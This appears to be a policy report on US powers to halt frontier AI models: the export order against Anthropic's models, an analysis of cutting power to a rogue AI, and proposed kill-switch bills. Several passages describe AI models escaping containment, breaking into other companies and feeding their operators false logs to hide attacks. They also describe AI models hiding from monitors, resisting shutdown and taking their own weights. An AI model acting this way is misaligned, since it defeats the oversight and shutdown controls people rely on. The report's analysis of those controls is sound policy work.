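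On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the first recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

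Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after an 18-day halt. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

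In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic offered government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and advance copies of its reports on how people misuse its models.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented a company that sued over the order, so it was not neutral, but the criticism is sound. A halt that ends when one official is satisfied can also become a bargaining tool. Early access to future models may be good policy, but it has little to do with whether Amazon's technique still worked on Fable.

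### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item.

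Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule. If a Texas chipmaker shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in California.

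The bureau usually imposes new controls by publishing a rule, which may involve a period for public comment. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters typically concerned particular customers, and an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

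The letter also let Commerce act alone. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off, and that this one had no interagency review. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it also leaves out the people most likely to notice that an order is too broad.

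Congress wasn't much better informed than the public. On 18 June several House members wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about its new use of export controls. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that they relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" to understand what the department had done. Reporters had obtained copies of Lutnick's letter by then, but the department had not published it when Anthropic's models went offline. If Anthropic had also kept quiet, its customers would not have been told why they had lost a service they were paying for.

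Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the concern had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But the provision covers particular countries and uses, while the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Denmark. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

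Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817) fits a worldwide order better. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department had never before used it against a commercially available AI model. Under both provisions, officials can act on their judgement of what might happen if the item got into the wrong hands, even if the president hasn't declared an emergency and nothing has gone wrong. However, both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order's legality depends on whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

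### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model runs in a data centre and the user receives an answer but never a copy of the model. Rozenshtein therefore asks whether the government thinks Anthropic is exporting the weights, the answers or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users and would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

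A more inventive argument is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign hacker how to build a controlled cyberweapon, its answer may count as information necessary to develop that weapon. But most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons. To justify a blanket ban on this basis, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter never mentioned answers. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that they might help someone build.

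In practice, the order restricted access to the models, and the government's past position is a serious obstacle to treating access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, provided that they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought the department lacked this power, though a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means.

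Harvard Law Review also examines the word "release", on which the deemed export rule depends. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a foreigner who briefly sees an item has not necessarily received a release of its technology, because the item has to reveal that technology. It added that potential access is not a release either. A chatbot user sees only text, not the model's weights or code.

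The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison works well for a single user asking ordinary questions, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model. A narrower order could have dealt with such a laboratory.

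Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both think that the government's legal framework covers model weights and that remote use is the hard case, though Rozenshtein calls the framework "facially plausible" and Harvard Law Review calls its backing "novel and uncertain". An order limited to weights would probably survive in court, but the order that Anthropic obeyed was much more vulnerable.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington after losing access to Fable. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) and TechRadar's *'Way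 out of line'*. The controls ended a week later, and Legion then dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge has therefore ruled on whether remote use is an export.

Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in Anthropic's position might also get faster and better results by negotiating. That is probably sound advice for one company that wants its product back on the market, but if every developer follows it, the government could issue several more such orders without a court ever deciding whether they are lawful.

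### A voluntary system with an order behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so officials can look for dangerous hacking abilities and other national security problems. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". It expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or permit.

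Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that it created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it compulsory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Events soon supported Heath's concern. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and cooperated on reducing its risks, but still received a 90-minute deadline three days after release.

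The system became less voluntary from then on. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still decline a review, but it now has to consider that the government might order its model withdrawn.

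The administration had still not published its review framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, lists some questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy may be justified for the hacking tests, since they could help attackers, but it is harder to see why a company should not know whether its model is covered.

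On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is a member. According to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, he promised to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. The announcement gave the task force no new legal powers, so a department that already has the necessary powers, such as Commerce, would still have to order any halt.

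In response to the order, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI, Sobhan reported. If other countries build frontier models for this reason, a future American order will stop a smaller share of the world's dangerous systems.

### Why a domestic halt would be harder

The all-American Ohio company from the earlier example could comply with a letter identical to Lutnick's without changing anything, because it has no foreign staff or users to cut off. Deleting hospital records in Cleveland is not an export. If the company's model copied its own weights to a server in another country, that would look much more like an export, but under an export order the government could only punish the company for the transfer. It would have no clear power to make the company turn off the original model.

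Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noticed. Once a developer can check nationality when people log in, it could comply with the same letter by blocking foreigners and keeping the model available to Americans in the United States. As companies prepare for another export order, such orders will become less effective as a way to shut a model down for everyone.

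The order also left Anthropic's American employees legally free to keep running both models inside the company and to train their successors. This mattered little when the concern was outsiders misusing a product, but it would be a serious gap if the danger came from an internal model, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied. It switched off its best products the same night and spent the next two weeks working with the officials who had issued the order. If a developer refused to comply, the government would have to go to court and defend the claim that using a model is an export.

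## Could a shutdown order be carried out?

President Trump has hinted that the government could switch off a dangerous AI system, saying we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could cut off its electricity both quickly and lawfully.

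They are concerned with a medium-sized emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable computers in the United States and its developer cannot shut it down. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake.

### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues set out six increasingly drastic responses. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

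| Step | Who acts | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, and the company using the model (the deployer) | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system conceals its activity |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody knows about all of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
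| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private companies must all act; the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the electric grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers outside the United States |

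If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They consider cutting the power a weak fallback at best.

The earlier steps might fail because the developer is unwilling to act, has no control over the system, or can no longer trust its monitoring. They might also fail because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. OpenAI had a version of this last problem when its staff restarted the tests before the Hugging Face break-in. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures may well happen together, since a capable system could deceive the people who would otherwise stop it.

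### When the developer cooperates

A halt is easiest when the developer runs the model on its own computers and wants to stop it. OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It does this through a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that tracks research jobs in which models produce output, including training, testing and data processing.

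A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. A running job repeatedly requests model output from OpenAI's servers, which check each time whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the servers reject its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers use a temporary copy of the permissions, which takes a little while to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

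If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse the requests it governs until it is working again. This design is sensible for an emergency because a fault stops the models instead of leaving them running unsupervised. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

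The 35 seconds also exclude the time a person or an automated monitor takes to decide to stop the job. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

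A president's order would also take time to reach the right person at the company. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for customers worldwide less than seven hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. A government could therefore reasonably expect a cooperative developer to shut down a model the same day, as long as the developer controls every copy.

### An agent on rented computers

In Colgan and colleagues' main example, that control is missing. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model to run privately and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing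 wrong because the agent is giving it false logs.

The example involves several companies, and at each one an order would have to reach a particular person.

The firm's head of security could increase the monitoring, but the records would show nothing unusual. A victim, such as a hospital, would probably have to raise the alarm, and the head of security would have to trust the hospital's report over the firm's own logs.

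At the second step, the firm's IT administrator could cancel the agent's passwords and keys, with help from whoever manages the firm's account at its computing supplier. But the agent has created more under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list, so they could cancel only the ones they know about. Administrators at the few hundred affected organisations would also have to look for unauthorised accounts in their own systems, and no single order is likely to reach all of them in a day.

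The chief executive of the company that developed the model may be unable to shut down this agent. A letter to the developer was enough in June, but here the licence governs what the firm may build and sell and doesn't give the developer operational control of the agent or the computers. The chief executive could obey a shutdown order immediately and withdraw the model from every other customer, and this agent could still keep running.

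The chief executive of the firm that leases the computers would be a better choice. The executive could tell staff to stop the agent, and if that worked, no further steps would be needed. I suspect most executives would do so once an official showed them evidence from the victims. But the agent is a commercial product and the firm's records look clean, so its lawyers might advise waiting for a court order. If the official calls on a Saturday night, nobody may answer the phone.

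The fourth step falls to the manager of the colocation building, who could switch off the firm's computers and leave the other tenants' computers running. A manager who did this because of a phone call from the federal government might expose the building's owner to a lawsuit from the firm, and would have good reason to ask for a court order first. Government lawyers would then need to find a judge, explain what the agent had done, and identify which machines to switch off.

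To cut the building's internet connection instead, the government would need help from network engineers at every carrier serving the building, and perhaps from the operator of an internet exchange, where separate networks join. Missing even one connection could leave the agent online. The president's wartime power over wire communications would be little help.

The last person is the supervisor in the local utility's control room. The utility supplies electricity to the whole building, so disconnecting the building would affect every tenant. Its batteries and generators would probably then take over. To turn those off, the government would have to go back to the building manager, whose refusal had led it to call the utility.

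### Finding the computers and cutting their power

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the hardware, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

A dangerous system may be hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A frontier training site is huge and hard to hide, but many smaller, less visible sites could run the finished model. *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (Sattler, 2026) describes a critical lack of data on the number, size and location of American data centres. Some owners conceal where they plan to build, citing security or competition. In the leased-computer example, investigators should be able to find the right building from the firm's bills. If nobody knew which firm was responsible, officials could use the Defense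 Production Act to demand records from likely suppliers, but this could take days.

Backup power is a more familiar problem. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, and 60 data centres that had been drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at the same time (Quartz, 2026). In February 2025, about 40 Virginia data centres switched to backup power simultaneously, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Energy Central's *The other downside of massive data centers*.

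The federal government now relies on data centres' ability to switch to backup power when electricity is short. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order allowed large electricity customers to be moved onto backup power if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These measures show that officials can get data centres to stop drawing on the grid, but the computers were meant to stay on.

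Some sites may not need the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered data centre in West Texas with no grid connection, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts 30 miles away. No utility could disconnect either site, so the government would have to cut off the gas supply or deal directly with the owner.

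Even where a site does depend on the grid, the rules were written for other emergencies. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that they weren't designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. In the leased-computer example, the agent has also broken into utilities, but access to a utility's billing records alone would not trigger the president's emergency power over the grid.

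Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their analysis applies to systems that can't do this quickly.

The paper makes a strong case against relying on a power cut, but it doesn't show that the government would be helpless. In June, Anthropic obeyed an order whose legal basis was doubtful. A building manager might do the same if the evidence were convincing and the official calling were senior enough. But planning on that cooperation is dangerous, because the power cut matters only after several people have already failed or refused to help.

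### What no American order reaches

An American order could take an open-weight model off an American website, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In principle, a court could order everyone in the United States with a copy to delete it, but officials would first have to find them all. People abroad could ignore the order.

Copies abroad are easier to stop when an American company controls them. A US developer that rents servers in Ireland must still obey American law, and it can usually turn those servers off from California. It cannot turn off a copy that a foreign customer runs privately or that thieves have stolen. Washington would need help from the country where that copy was running, and the two governments might disagree about whether there was an emergency.

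The United States has even less control over models that foreign companies build and run. The president could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model made by Z.ai or Moonshot, and could use sanctions to stop Americans from dealing with either company. These measures might hurt the developer, but its model could keep running in Beijing. Shutting it down there would require China's agreement, and Washington would need some way to verify that the model was no longer running.

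Other countries have the same problem with American models. The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. One objection, reported by Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, was that Britain would still face superintelligent systems created in the United States.

How much these gaps matter depends on the emergency. If one company's internal agent is attacking hospitals, stopping that agent is worthwhile even if similar models exist elsewhere. If any model with a certain hacking ability is dangerous, an American halt would mainly delay the danger. Perrigo estimated in July that open models were three to six months behind, which suggests the delay might be short unless foreign developers stopped too.

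### The cost of a sudden stop

A shutdown order can also do harm, and how much depends on what it covers. Withdrawing a public model affects all its users at once, whereas stopping one training run delays the developer and loses it money but hardly affects anyone else. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear what their proposed kill switches would shut off.

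The June halt was a fairly mild test because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models or to competitors' products. An order covering every frontier model would leave customers with far fewer alternatives.

The effect of a shutdown on hospitals would depend on what they use AI for. A doctor who uses a model to draft notes can go back to typing them. A hospital that relies on a model to prioritise urgent scans would need enough staff to take over that work immediately, and patients might wait longer if it had already cut those jobs. A bank that lost its fraud-detection model would have to choose between letting more suspicious payments through and delaying legitimate ones. A few hours' notice could make a big difference to both hospitals and banks, even if officials could not safely give more.

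The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of how disruptive an AI halt could be. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing hospitals to postpone operations and airlines to cancel thousands of flights. An AI halt would probably be easier to reverse, because a developer can restore access centrally, whereas many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. However, CrowdStrike's customers knew that everyone wanted their systems restored as soon as possible, while in an AI emergency the government might keep a model offline for weeks.

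Moving to another model or data centre may not be easy either. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruption at AI data centres can spread to other critical infrastructure, and that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. The group wants the government to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure. Designation could help protect the services that depend on them, but it might also make officials more reluctant to shut a data centre down.

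The armed forces may object too. A president who wanted to halt Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, might first have to overrule the Pentagon. In June, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's behalf in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of the company's data centres. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

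A sudden shutdown can also endanger the electricity supply, because power generation has to match demand. When the 60 Virginia data centres left the grid in 2024, the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues note in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) that a single large training campus can use as much power as a mid-sized city, and that its demand can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Unless seconds matter, officials should warn the grid operator before shutting down a site of that size and, where possible, reduce its demand in stages.

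Finally, a broad halt could take away tools that people need to deal with the emergency. If an order in July had made open models unavailable, Hugging Face would have had to analyse its break-in without GLM 5.2. An order that stopped only the attacking agents would have left the model available, but officials would first have had to find out whose agents they were.

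## What new shutdown powers have been proposed?

Members of Congress have proposed several bills for stopping dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by 5 December 2026. The bills differ most over who would have the power to shut a system down. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the homeland security secretary, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave it with the companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw the most capable systems, whether or not there was an emergency.

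### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill in the House on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had a draft before OpenAI had traced the break-in.

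Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill gives the president no formal role, but in practice the president could tell the secretary what to do and dismiss one who refused.

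#### What would trigger an order

The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind occurs when a model acts in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and the conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Another occurs when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission.

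Only the first kind requires harm. RAND's definition of loss of control includes potentially catastrophic consequences, but the bill's does not, so a coding agent that pursued a harmless goal of its own might qualify. The main protection against overuse is that the secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened, even though Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If a laboratory test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the secretary could not order it off the market on that evidence alone. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment) or other structured testing.

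The bill would therefore probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, which was based on what people might do with Fable and Mythos. It's unclear whether the bill would have covered the July break-in. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were taking part in a structured test, and the government could have replied that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents broke into another company.

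#### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

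These conditions leave out some of the systems that caused trouble in 2026. OpenAI never offered the research model behind the July intrusion to anyone, so the company could argue that the bill did not cover it. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released this year would also be exempt until next year at the earliest, because it earned nothing last year. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June, three days after its release. A court might instead apply the test to a company's whole AI business. The secretary could also change the definitions, which the bill requires CISA to update within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

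#### What companies would have to build and obey

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model producing output, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated approach, starting with measures such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, and the possibility of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as hospitals that depend on a model.

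An emergency order could require any of the same four actions. The bill does not mention training, although the secretary might argue that pausing a training run was a proportionate response. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could study what went wrong and the company could restore the model later. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, and CISA would then check that it had.

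Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian agency about the Medicare breach, so a 15-day limit would be an improvement. But 15 days is far too long in an emergency, when the government may need to act within hours.

#### How long an order would last, and how a company could appeal

The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

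This is more than Anthropic received in June, but only the company under the order could appeal this way. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued after losing access to Fable, would need another legal basis for a challenge. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

The bill, H.R. 9917, is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

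### What the bill would change for a company that refuses

In the earlier Ohio example, an all-American company refuses to turn off a model that is deleting hospital records. If the company were large enough for the Kill Switch Act to cover it, the secretary could find a loss-of-control scenario on the first day, without waiting to add up deaths or damage. The order could require the company to stop running the model. The bill's biggest addition to current law is that the government would not need to declare an emergency, identify a foreign interest or point to a shortage.

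The company might claim that it intended the deletions. That would undermine the finding of a loss-of-control scenario, which depends on the model pursuing an unintended goal. But few executives would try it, because deliberately destroying hospitals' records is a federal crime and the claim would be close to a confession.

A more likely problem is that the company would ignore the order. The secretary could fine it up to $20 million a day, whereas the maximum fine under the DPA is $10,000. At $20 million a day, the fines would reach $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a company to be covered by the bill, in 25 days. But the secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill has no prison sentence, while the DPA allows up to a year. The bill also doesn't authorise officials to enter the data centre and switch off the machines.

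To force a shutdown, the secretary would refer the case to the attorney general, who would ask a federal court for an order. The government would also end up in court under the DPA, where its lawyers would have to argue that a 1950 power to "allocate" facilities includes a power to close one for safety reasons. They would have a much easier case under the Kill Switch Act, because they would have to show that the model had done something on a list that Congress wrote with AI in mind. That list would also largely answer the objection, raised in the tariff case, that Congress must speak clearly before the executive claims a major power.

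The bill would do much less in Colgan and colleagues' example of an agent on rented computers. The mid-sized firm that adapted the agent runs it only for its own use, so the bill would probably not cover the firm. It would cover the company that developed the underlying model, but that company has no control over the firm's copy. DW criticizes the bill more generally, saying that even if it passed, the system would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. That is true on the first day, but companies that don't cooperate could then face the court order and the fines.

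### Leaving the switch with the companies

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. The worst case he described was a model that improved itself until nobody could control it.

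The government would issue no order under the bill, so a company would have nothing to appeal and there would be no time limit to set. The bill would help a developer that wanted to stop its model but had not built a reliable way to do so. In Ohio, where the company refuses to stop, the company would have a working switch but could still choose not to use it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets a bill advance if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul instead suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected this as another source of delay. The Senate never voted on the bill itself.

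Paul's objection applies less to the Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds exclude doctors and almost every software company. The bill might still cover a very large supplier of hospital software built on a frontier model, because it also applies to companies that operate systems incorporating the technology.

California came closer than Congress to requiring a shutdown switch. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training the largest models. The requirement covered both training and use, but only for copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, contains no shutdown requirement. California issued recommendations on the subject on 18 November 2026, but they do not bind any company, and the state's new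 legislature does not meet until 7 December.

### Banning superintelligence in advance

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the regulator as a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

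The sponsors argue that AI companies have already promised to stop in some circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" and similar statements from Meta and Anthropic, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to follow through. It also cites the July incident and the use of AI to create new viruses.

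This bill's ban and pause would apply from the start, without an emergency trigger. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The ban would be permanent, while the pause would end when the regulator was ready. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which normally means dissolving them. The summary mentions neither an appeal nor a shutdown mechanism that companies would have to install.

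The bill's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. The summary includes any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. Axios noted that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, the bill might ban a product that was already on sale.

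In the Ohio case, the bill could make the model illegal before it attacked anyone, if it met the definition. The threat of prison might also deter executives who would treat a fine as a business cost. But the summary describes no quick procedure for stopping a model that falls short of superintelligence and is already doing harm, such as a fairly ordinary agent that is deleting hospital records.

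### Why Sanders's emergency speech had no legal effect

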